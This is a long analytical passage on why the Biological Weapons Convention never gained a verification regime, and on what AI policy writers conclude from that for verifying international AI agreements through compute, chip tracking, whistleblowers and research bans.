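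Barack Obama's election was a good test of whether the Bush administration's dislike of multilateral agreements had been the real obstacle. In December 2009 his under secretary of state for arms control, Ellen Tauscher, told the parties that the United States would not try to revive the negotiations. Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* quotes her as saying that a legally binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security". Two years later another State Department official, Thomas Countryman, said the United States had no "ideological objection" to verification and strongly supported it for nuclear and chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Stresses Transparency in Address to BWC Review Conference*.

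Obama's refusal suggests that the problem went deeper than one president's preferences, though detection may not have been his officials' only concern. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) lists several others that remained, including the cost of inspections, the exposure of weak points in American biodefence and the loss of drug companies' secrets. Russia and Iran were also still making the demands they had made in the 1990s.

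For years the parties agreed on little beyond when to meet. At the 2016 Review Conference they could not agree on a programme of work, and left it to the following year's meeting. In November 2021 President Biden's national security adviser urged delegations to give up "old all-or-nothing mindsets" (Sullivan (2021), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*). He wanted practical measures soon, as well as work on the harder question of compliance.

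The Ninth Review Conference accepted much of this approach in December 2022. It set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects, which brought verification back into formal discussion after 21 years. Ward led the American team, according to *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, EIN Presswire's copy of an official American statement. Like the mandate he had criticised in 2004, the new one put verification alongside cooperation under Article X, but it did not make definitions a separate subject.

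### Who has held up the working group

The Working Group has 60 days of meetings over four years. It can adopt its report only by consensus, and the report then goes to the next Review Conference or to an earlier special conference, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The parties hoped to finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force, but the group's seventh session closed that December without an agreed report.

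The annual meeting that followed was meant to last three days, but Russia raised procedural objections for the third year running, and the parties closed the meeting on the first day without discussing any substantive issue. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia.

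The group has agreed on steadily more of the draft report since then. Delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 60% of the text at the start of the February 2026 session, 75% at its end, and 93.5% by the end of the August session. These figures exaggerate how close the group is to finishing, because they measure the amount of text agreed and delegates have left the hardest text until last. Every agreement is also provisional, so a delegation can withdraw from everything it has agreed to if the group fails to agree on the whole report.

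Even complete success would not give the treaty inspectors. The draft calls for the Review Conference to set up another group, open to all parties, to work on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus in favour of this new group but several disputes over what it should discuss:

- Some delegations insist that all verification measures must be legally binding. Others would combine binding measures with voluntary ones.
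- The United States wants the group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others want verification to cover more of the treaty, and some of them would include the promises of cooperation in Article X.
- Delegations disagree about whether the annual meeting should be able to take decisions, or whether every decision should wait for a Review Conference, which normally takes place once every five years.

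The argument over Article X has changed little since the 1990s. Importing countries still want to be able to challenge refused export licences, while exporting countries still want the final say. The draft provides for one new body to give scientific advice and another to promote cooperation, and delegates have worked to make the two texts mirror each other because some governments want both bodies to have equal prominence. In August, the delegates did agree on one paragraph about transfer restrictions, after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said.

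CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the draft report. Their ministers met a week before the August session and announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But the United States has also held up parts of the text. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding", opposed a reference to biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, and objected to letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund. Every other delegation that spoke on the fund issue disagreed with the United States.

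The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14 to 16 December will then set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand a matching body for cooperation, and the bargaining that Ward complained about would be avoided. But the Protocol does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, so verification under it would leave out most of what a system for the BWC would have to check.

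### An AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a new campaign to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who had heard American officials reject verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the speech a real change in American rhetoric and urges diplomats to take advantage of it, but predicts that no AI system will close the gap in the treaty by itself.

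The administration has said very little about its proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that no fact sheet or working paper followed. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect attacks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI.

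Some of these uses could be valuable. UNSCOM caught Iraq by comparing trade records with hospital needs, and software that did this for every country might produce more good leads. But someone would still have to supply the records and have the authority to follow the leads. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI can improve how parties compare and interpret information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. In August 2026, the American delegation expressed doubts about binding measures, which suggests that Trump's speech has not yet changed the US position on the most important issue.

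### Which explanation fits the record

American doubts about verification don't fully explain American policy, because four administrations shared them but disagreed about whether an imperfect protocol was worth having. According to Ward, the George H. W. Bush administration blocked formal negotiations in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify the treaty, and accepted the VEREX study only as a compromise. Clinton's officials had the same doubts but supported a protocol anyway. George W. Bush's officials rejected it, and Obama's refused to reopen it.

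Washington's rejection explains why the talks ended in July 2001 and not later, but not why Russia has obstructed the annual meetings since, or why the other countries chose not to go on without the United States.

Recent talks partly support Ward's explanation. The demands he described in 2004 have returned in the working group, sometimes from the same countries, so they were not just a pretext for governments that expected an American veto. But similar demands did not prevent agreement on the chemical treaty, so they were probably not enough to prevent agreement on a biological one.

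The most plausible explanation is that violations are hard to detect and an agreement required political concessions. Governments expected chemical inspections to reveal a good deal, so they made the concessions needed to get them. Biological inspections were likely to reveal much less, so fewer governments were willing to give up export controls, expose their companies or fight a hostile Senate for them. The difficulty of detection did not make a protocol impossible, but it made the benefit too small to justify these concessions. The US administration that took office in 2001 then brought in officials who thought the benefit was close to zero.

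This is a judgement, because the negotiation never reached its final bargaining, and someone who trusts the July statements more than the May ones could reasonably blame Washington more. It is harder to defend the claim that the BWC failed simply because nobody can verify compliance in biology, since most of the governments negotiating were prepared to try.

### What has partly filled the gap

The parties still exchange the yearly declarations they began in the 1980s, but in recent years only roughly half of them have filed one. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that the declarations also vary in quality. A government that wants to reassure its neighbours can publish a lot about its biodefence work, but one with something to hide can leave it out or file nothing. So many innocent countries fail to file that a missing declaration arouses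 little suspicion. The working group agreed in August on a paragraph about improving the system. Russia had wanted the paragraph to cover existing proposals, including its own proposal that parties declare military laboratories abroad.

Export controls do more to hinder a weapons programme because a supplier can refuse to ship the goods. The Australia Group has 43 members, including the European Union. Its lists cover germs, toxins and equipment such as fermenters, and each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. These controls work best against a country that has to import what it needs, as Iraq did with its growth media. They are much less useful against a country with its own biotechnology industry. Ward observed in 2004 that almost all the relevant equipment was already available in nearly every part of the world.

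Screening DNA orders is a newer check. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If an order looks suspicious, the company can ask questions or refuse the order. Screening could stop someone from assembling a virus they cannot get from nature or another laboratory, but it would do little to stop a government that can make its own DNA.

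American rules on screening have been uncertain since 2025. The Trump administration questioned a 2024 policy that required sellers of genetic material to check their customers, and the president ordered a revised version by August 2025. It had still not appeared a year later, according to *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. The White House biosecurity team had about 30 people at the end of Biden's presidency, but it had since shrunk so much that at times no official worked on the subject full-time.

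Screening also faces a technical problem, because a company that looks only for close matches to known dangerous sequences might miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. The working group's chairman opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

Export controls and DNA screening both act on physical inputs. Before sending a fermenter or a strand of DNA, a supplier can ask who wants it and why. Nobody has to enter the buyer's laboratory, so the buyer's other secrets are safer than during an inspection. But the supplier learns only what the buyer ordered and the purpose the buyer claims, and neither system can show how the buyer uses the goods after they arrive.

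## How AI policy writers have used the failure

Export controls and DNA screening both check things that someone has to buy. Many people who want an international agreement on AI propose checking computer chips for much the same reason, and some mention the BWC, though they draw different lessons from it. Some cite the treaty to show that a ban without inspectors invites cheating. Others treat it as evidence that certain technologies are very hard to inspect, or as a reminder that governments can reject a system of checks for political reasons. Only the argument about hard-to-inspect technologies leads naturally to checking chips.

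### The treaty as a warning about unchecked promises

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and deployment, notes that the BWC lacks formal verification and "has been notoriously violated". Wasil and colleagues make the same point at greater length, comparing the BWC with the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. They blame the treaty's failure to detect Biopreparat on its lack of verification and its reliance on governments' self-reporting.

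The treaty gave nobody the job of looking for Biopreparat, but inspectors might not have found it either, because they can look in the wrong places. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on the facilities that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite it, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear systems, though states are known to have attempted very few serious violations under them. The nuclear record suggests that inspectors alone are not enough and that an agreement also needs some way to find what a government has not declared, which Mahley thought was impossible in biology.

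Detecting a violation may also achieve little by itself. Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council and the matter stayed largely unresolved. The chemical treaty also lets a state demand a challenge inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no state has done so.

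The BWC could count as a partial success, since almost every country has renounced biological weapons under it without inspections, but this is not a good reason to expect an unverified AI treaty to work. The negotiators of 1971 accepted a treaty without verification partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. Wasil and colleagues expect AI to have great strategic value, so they think an AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

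The BWC's failure does not establish what negotiators of an AI agreement should verify. The methods that Wasil and colleagues mention include on-site inspections, access to a developer's code, access to data centres (buildings that house large numbers of computers), and chips that alert an international authority when they detect unauthorised software or suspicious network connections. Some of these methods concern compute and others, such as reading code, do not, and their account of the BWC is compatible with both kinds.

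### Two mistakes about the treaty

Some of this literature gets the BWC wrong. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on measures that might build confidence between states about AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), list the BWC with the chemical and nuclear treaties as agreements that all "include mechanisms for third-party verification". The BWC has no such mechanism, only a right for member states to complain to the Security Council.

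Because of the mistake, they missed a useful example. The workshop recommended several voluntary measures, including "system cards", in which developers describe an AI system's purpose, limitations and test results. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders have trouble checking these documents, and that rival states may exaggerate or understate what their systems can do. The BWC's yearly declarations have the same weakness, and many parties still don't file them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voluntary disclosure will develop into something stricter.

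Wasil and colleagues make a different mistake. They write that in 2001 the United States rejected a protocol proposed by VEREX. VEREX only studied possible checks. The United States rejected Tóth's composite text, which grew out of the Ad Hoc Group's later negotiations. VEREX had reported favourably on what was technically possible, so attributing the draft to it makes the US decision look like a rejection of the experts' findings. The draft was a political compromise, full of limits on visits and exemptions for defence laboratories that governments had bargained over for six years.

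Wasil and colleagues also give two different reasons for the American decision. In their summary they cite concern about proprietary information, but in their account of the treaty they cite concern that the protocol would not detect violations. Mahley raised both objections, but they call for different remedies in AI. If the main problem was protecting secrets, AI researchers should work on inspections that reveal less. If it was detecting violations, they should look for something that inspectors can recognise more easily, and better protection for secrets would not help much.

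### Biology as a reason to check something physical

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help design arms control for military AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they bring up the BWC while discussing objections to their position. They think a formal verification regime for biology was "politically unattainable" because of the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capabilities, and the dual-use nature of most biological technology. They think military AI is probably harder still, because software is intangible, development is fast, supply chains are complex, and civilian and military applications are difficult to tell apart.

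This explanation is closer to the history than the claim that nobody can verify biology, because it presents the technical difficulties as obstacles to a political agreement. But the three factors don't distinguish biology from chemistry very well. The chemical treaty also had to deal with many companies and dual-use technology, yet it has inspectors. A better explanation would have to include how much governments expected to learn from a visit.

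Fujimoto and Benz also argue that successful verification has relied on physical measurements that experts from different countries can repeat. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously.

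Elsewhere Fujimoto and Benz recommend research on monitoring compute because compute is quantifiable, though they do not present this as the answer to the BWC's problems. Their proposal is unusually narrow, since they suggest applying compute rules only to military systems. They consider such rules contentious for general-purpose AI, partly because of the possible effects on innovation and privacy. They also suspect that compute is more closely related to particular risks in military systems, and they call for experiments to find out. But a military-only rule requires somebody to decide which computing is military, a difficulty they list among the reasons AI may be harder to verify than biology.

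Shoker and colleagues state the preference for hardware more directly, explaining that efforts to detect the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and can evade monitoring. They doubt that this will be enough, since better algorithms, freely available models and cheap online access to commercial models let people do more without buying advanced chips. Their reasoning cannot rest on the failure of biological verification, because they believe the BWC has verification.

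Daley makes the most explicit comparison between biology and compute. He starts from Vaynman and Volpe's contrast between biotechnology and missile silos, which are large, fixed and visible from outside, and places compute "uneasily between" them. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to find than a fermenter in a back room because it is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a fragile supply chain. But the same cluster may do permitted research one week and military or intelligence work the next, so once inspectors have found it, it looks more like biology.

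Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips it covers, and monitors would follow the run. Both countries could keep developing AI and would give up only the option of doing a very large run in secret. He thinks verifying training compute is defensible in the near term, but not permanently.

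### The treaty as a political failure

Daley thinks the nature of biology only partly explains why the convention has no inspectors. He writes that the protocol talks "also failed through ordinary politics", including disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and that the technology made these disputes harder to settle. This fits the record of the negotiations well.

Finding a better thing to inspect solves only part of the problem if politics can end a workable system. Recent nuclear arms control shows this more clearly than the BWC does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, covered weapons that each side could count. Its inspections had worked for years, and the missiles had not become harder to verify. But Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the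 treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Fujimoto and Benz note that the treaty expired in February 2026.

Wasil and colleagues draw another political lesson, about how organisations make decisions. When every member has to agree, one can block everything, as they think Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The BWC's working group runs this risk because it can adopt a report only by consensus. A treaty between two countries avoids this problem but can collapse when they fall out, a danger New START illustrates. Changing what is verified would not remove either risk.

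Daley worries about how opponents of an AI agreement might use technical doubts. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, experts realised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice or what other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue the same way, citing every imaginable means of evading it as proof that it cannot be verified.

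This is a fair warning, but it could also become an excuse for ignoring good objections. Mahley's point about the incomplete list of biological sites was valid, because a short list severely limits what random visits can find. Daley accepts that some challenges to an AI agreement will expose real defects, and recommends testing them against methods of cheating that the parties have agreed beforehand to consider. Some of the tests could be public. A panel that both sides trust would handle the more sensitive ones. It would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep its methods secret to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat. Mahley's low opinion of biological inspections would have been worth testing this way.

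He also points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a decisive and lasting advantage from being first has little reason to tell its rivals about its training runs, even if monitoring is cheap and reliable.

### Reaching compute by way of nuclear weapons

The more detailed proposals for checking chips take nuclear arms control as their model. Baker chose it because it offers far more experience, with more than a dozen agreements that require verification. The rest of arms control since the Second World War has produced only two major ones, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker considers an AI treaty covering training on large numbers of specialised chips and concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed.

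Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, begins with a similar comparison. The same kinds of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them, but governments found a way to permit one use and check for the other. Shavit proposes a similar system for AI. Chips would keep limited records of their activity, inspectors would examine a sample of them, and governments would track new chips through the supply chain. The system would aim to detect forbidden large training runs without exposing developers' models or data. Both Shavit and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also cite work by Sastry and colleagues that makes a more general case for governing AI through computing power.

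These proposals rest mainly on the claim that chips resemble nuclear material in the ways that matter to an inspector. The BWC's failure only adds a contrasting case, and the proposals would lose little without it. The contrast is suggestive, since nuclear inspectors had something to count and biological inspectors would have had very little. But the two negotiations also differed in how dangerous governments thought the weapons were, how many companies had secrets at stake and what each side wanted in return. The comparison therefore cannot show that having something to count is why one treaty got inspections and the other did not.

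Lessons drawn from nuclear arms control are likely to be slightly optimistic, because a study of working inspection systems mostly covers cases in which governments managed to agree. Baker recognises that verification is only one possible obstacle to an AI treaty. The BWC is therefore a useful addition, because it shows what can happen when experts think some checks are feasible and governments still don't adopt them.

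Baker's history also gives a reason to criticise the American decision of 2001. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections under the non-proliferation regime covered only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly if they become more worried. By the same reasoning, a weak biological protocol might have been worth having as a start. Mahley would have replied that strengthening this one would not have helped, because he thought even the most intrusive inspections would not produce useful information.

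### The argument in five premises

The case for compute usually appears in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Verification failed in biology because the work is small, dispersed and hard to tell from lawful work.
2. AI algorithms and know-how share those features.
3. Training the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, needs many specialised chips, which outsiders can find and count.
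4. The amount of compute used in training tracks dangerous capabilities closely enough, and for long enough, to be worth limiting or monitoring.
5. Inspectors can check chips at a cost in secrets that states will bear.

The conclusion is that an international agreement on AI should verify compute rather than algorithms.

Daley comes closest to making this whole argument, though he doubts several of its premises more than a summary suggests. Fujimoto and Benz supply most of the second premise when they describe software as intangible and hard to classify. Shavit supplies much of the third by noting that the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. He admits that the proposal depends on the fourth premise, that large-scale training will remain important. Baker hopes that preparation will make the fifth premise true, but Daley thinks nobody has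 yet shown that it is.

The first two premises are reasons to avoid algorithms, and the other three are reasons to choose chips. These three could be true even if the first two were false, so someone who had never heard of the BWC could still argue that chips are countable, informative and safe to inspect. The case for compute needs all three, and if one is wrong, the failure in biology doesn't make up for it. A reader who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be about 51% confident in all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They are not really independent, because better algorithms that reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would weaken the third and fourth premises at once.

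The argument also compares compute only with algorithms, and not with other sources of evidence. Most of what the outside world learned about Biopreparat came from defectors, and purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons program. An AI agreement might similarly protect employees who report violations or require companies to keep records of their work. The five premises do not rule out these measures, so they support checking compute alongside other things, perhaps as the main check, more strongly than they support checking compute alone.

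### What the history shows about the first premise

The first premise is partly true, but it conflates two different failures. The BWC's parties failed to agree on whether to send inspectors, so inspections under the treaty were never tried. UN inspectors did try to verify Iraq's biological disarmament, with powers that no voluntary treaty is likely to grant. They exposed the programme after about four years but could not establish exactly how much Iraq had made.

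The evidence for the premise's three features is also uneven. Biological weapons work can be small, as Project Bacchus showed, but the Soviet and Iraqi programmes were large. Small-scale work is much more plausible for a terrorist group or a very cautious government.

Relevant sites are dispersed in a country like the United States, but they were much less dispersed in Iraq, where a small team could monitor them. Dispersal therefore depends on how much ordinary biotechnology a country has, and the problem is worst in the rich countries whose consent a treaty most needs.

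The strongest evidence is for the difficulty of telling forbidden work from lawful work. The clearest example is Al Hakam, which an inspection team wrongly cleared in 1994. Better information made a large difference even there, because later teams that knew about Iraq's imports were not fooled in the same way.

The premise overstates the technology's role in leaving the convention without a verification regime. Clinton's officials supported a protocol even though they doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, and the disputes over secrets and export controls also stood in the way. The technology made these disputes harder to overcome by reducing what governments could expect to gain from inspections.

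A more accurate first premise would be that governments did not expect biological inspections to reveal enough to justify what they would have to give up. AI negotiators would still have a good reason to look for something that inspectors can find and recognise. But a more visible object may not be enough, since governments would still have to decide that checking it was worth the concessions.

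## Whether computing power is easier to verify than biology

The second premise of the argument for compute is that AI algorithms and know-how share the features that make biological work hard to inspect. In one respect they are even harder to inspect. Growing anthrax requires a vessel and growth media, and Iraq's imports of such media helped to expose its programme, but a computer file needs no such supplies. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Another copy costs almost nothing, and an inspector who found one copy could not tell how many others existed.

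Training methods take up even less space. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and inspectors cannot verify that someone has forgotten an idea.

Testing an idea requires chips, but often very few. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, of the computing power used to develop the innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than that of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. In total computation, the figure is around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s at full speed could perform in about a day and a half. Scher considers a cluster this small effectively undetectable.

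However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large training run, and some of the most important innovations have a different effect at large scale. A secret team could therefore generate ideas almost invisibly but might need a much larger, more conspicuous cluster to find out which ones work at scale.

### Restricting research anyway

Some people want an agreement to restrict AI research despite these difficulties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers make more capable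 models without exceeding the limits. About half the innovations in Barnett's estimate needed no more than roughly a tenth of the monitoring threshold, so the limits on training would not have applied to them.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help to verify a research ban, though he concedes that five of them are not verification in the usual sense. Many rely on people rather than machines:

- Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.
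- Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to do with staff at the plants they visit.
- Analysts could read published research for signs of forbidden work. The IAEA does this with nuclear science.
- Investigators with an international warrant could search offices and computers for the notes and experimental records that most research produces.
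- Auditors could work full-time inside the leading AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

Publication records would mostly catch researchers who wanted others to read their work, perhaps because they opposed the ban. A secret government project would publish nothing, so a lack of publications would prove little. For covert projects, Scher has more confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also relies on people for three of its six layers of checks, which are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. It rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but warns that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are.

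The number of people involved strongly affects whether a secret project is exposed. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. A project with 500 participants would have a 99% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 would have about an 18% chance. Real organisations can keep secrets much better than this. On these assumptions, Biopreparat, with its tens of thousands of employees, should have been exposed almost at once, but Pasechnik did not defect until 1989. Fear and secrecy rules affect everyone in an organisation, so people's decisions to stay silent are not independent.

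Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI. That gives intelligence agencies a fairly short list of people to watch, but a secret project might need only a few of them. Watching them would be much less useful if AI systems took over most of the research. Investigators could no longer count on finding a human team to interview or recruit, and a violator would mainly need a capable model and the chips to run it.

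A research ban would also bring back the BWC's difficulty in judging purpose. Scher leaves open which research to forbid and admits that predicting the effects of research is inherently hard. A method for training models more cheaply could help a hospital, or it could help someone build a dangerous model sooner. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by limiting monitored training runs to approved methods. Inspectors could then treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research without working out what its inventor intended.

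This seems the most promising of the proposed checks on research, because it applies when an idea needs a lot of computing power. A secret team could develop a method on eight chips but would have to reveal it to use a large monitored cluster. The check would fail if the team had its own large cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

As the second premise holds, inspectors therefore cannot keep an inventory of algorithms, but that does not make research impossible to verify. A ban might be effective even with weak verification, since most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

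### Chips and fermenters

The third premise is that outsiders can find and count the chips used to train frontier models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking compute rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. A fermenter, the vessel in which a laboratory or factory grows microbes, is a useful comparison because it is also a physical object that someone has to buy.

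| Property | Advanced AI chips | Fermenters |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable: outsiders can find them | Easy in large numbers, because they need a lot of power and cooling | Hard, because one can sit in an ordinary building among legitimate equipment |
| Excludable: suppliers can deny access | Fairly easy while there are few suppliers | Possible against a country that has to import them |
| Quantifiable: a count is informative | Chips and running time give an upper limit on computation | Volume limits the size of a batch, but a small culture can grow into a large stock |
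| Concentrated: few companies matter | One company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Suppliers exist in much of the world |

Large computing clusters are much easier to detect than small ones. By early 2025, frontier developers were approaching clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw about one kilowatt, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite with an infrared camera. Eight chips need only about as much power as three electric kettles. Even a fairly large project can be hard to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an openly available language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

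A cheat could also split a large training run between several smaller sites. This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They worry that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on a single run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, but each would draw only about five megawatts. Detection therefore depends more on monitoring the supply chain than on recognising data centres from outside.

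That supply chain is unusually concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips efficient enough for large-scale AI training. Far more factories could make fermenters, and far more breweries could use them. But this concentration could disappear as more countries build advanced chip factories. Ansari warns that the period in which concentration makes hardware checks practical is already shrinking.

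Excludability may make an agreement harder to reach. Export controls caused one of the worst disputes in the BWC talks, and the Board acknowledges that they also make compute "contested". China, which the United States has barred from buying many advanced chips, could reasonably object to helping track a product that the United States may refuse to sell it. Refusing to sell chips to a developer also does not fully exclude it from compute, because the developer can rent time on chips in another country.

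Fermenters and chips can both be counted, but knowing the number of fermenters reveals little about what their owners grow in them. A count of chips is more useful because chips, unlike microbes, do not reproduce. Their number does not grow on its own, and multiplying their combined speed by their running time gives an upper limit on the computation they could have done.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on failures of cooperation, takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that AI compares badly with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every condition that helped arms control, and lists "verification impossibility" and low barriers to entry among AI's disadvantages. Both describe algorithms fairly well but are much less accurate for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. The BWC also has no verification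 regime, so biology is a poor example of success through verification.

### Forbidding a purpose or a quantity

The rules may differ even more than the things being inspected. Under the BWC's purpose test, an inspector who found a flask of anthrax would have to decide what it was for. A compute threshold rule forbids using more than a set amount of computation, or doing so without declaring it, so inspectors can look for violations without knowing why anyone wanted the model.

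The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would limit training runs and also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equivalent power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at full speed, would take about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which the treaty bans training. Keeping 5,000 such chips in an unregistered warehouse would be a violation even if nobody had switched them on, whereas finding an undeclared fermenter would only give an inspector under the BWC a reason to ask questions.

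Russia's proposed thresholds for germs and toxins would have been a poor measure of danger, because a small stock of germs can grow into a large one. Chip thresholds avoid this problem, since a government can only get more chips by making or acquiring them.

A limit on the quantity of compute does not make harmful training easier to recognise. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, large-scale compute has a big footprint but poor distinguishability. A threshold treats harmless and harmful runs alike, so enforcing it does not require telling them apart. Under the draft treaty, a medical model that took 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would be illegal, while a more dangerous model trained with half the permitted maximum could go ahead if the authorities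 approved it.

How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. A ban on large training runs would stop developers from training useful models that need them. Daley's proposal to declare and monitor large runs would do less harm to legitimate work, but governments would still have to decide whether a declared run was dangerous.

Measuring computing power presents inspectors with some of the same difficulty as verifying biology, because the chips that train AI models can also run climate models and other scientific programs. Shavit finds no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training an AI model or doing something else, and power use alone is not enough to show which. Ansari describes software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy from several measurements of a computer's activity, but only in data centres whose operators cooperate. Researchers have not systematically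 tested it against operators who disguise their work.

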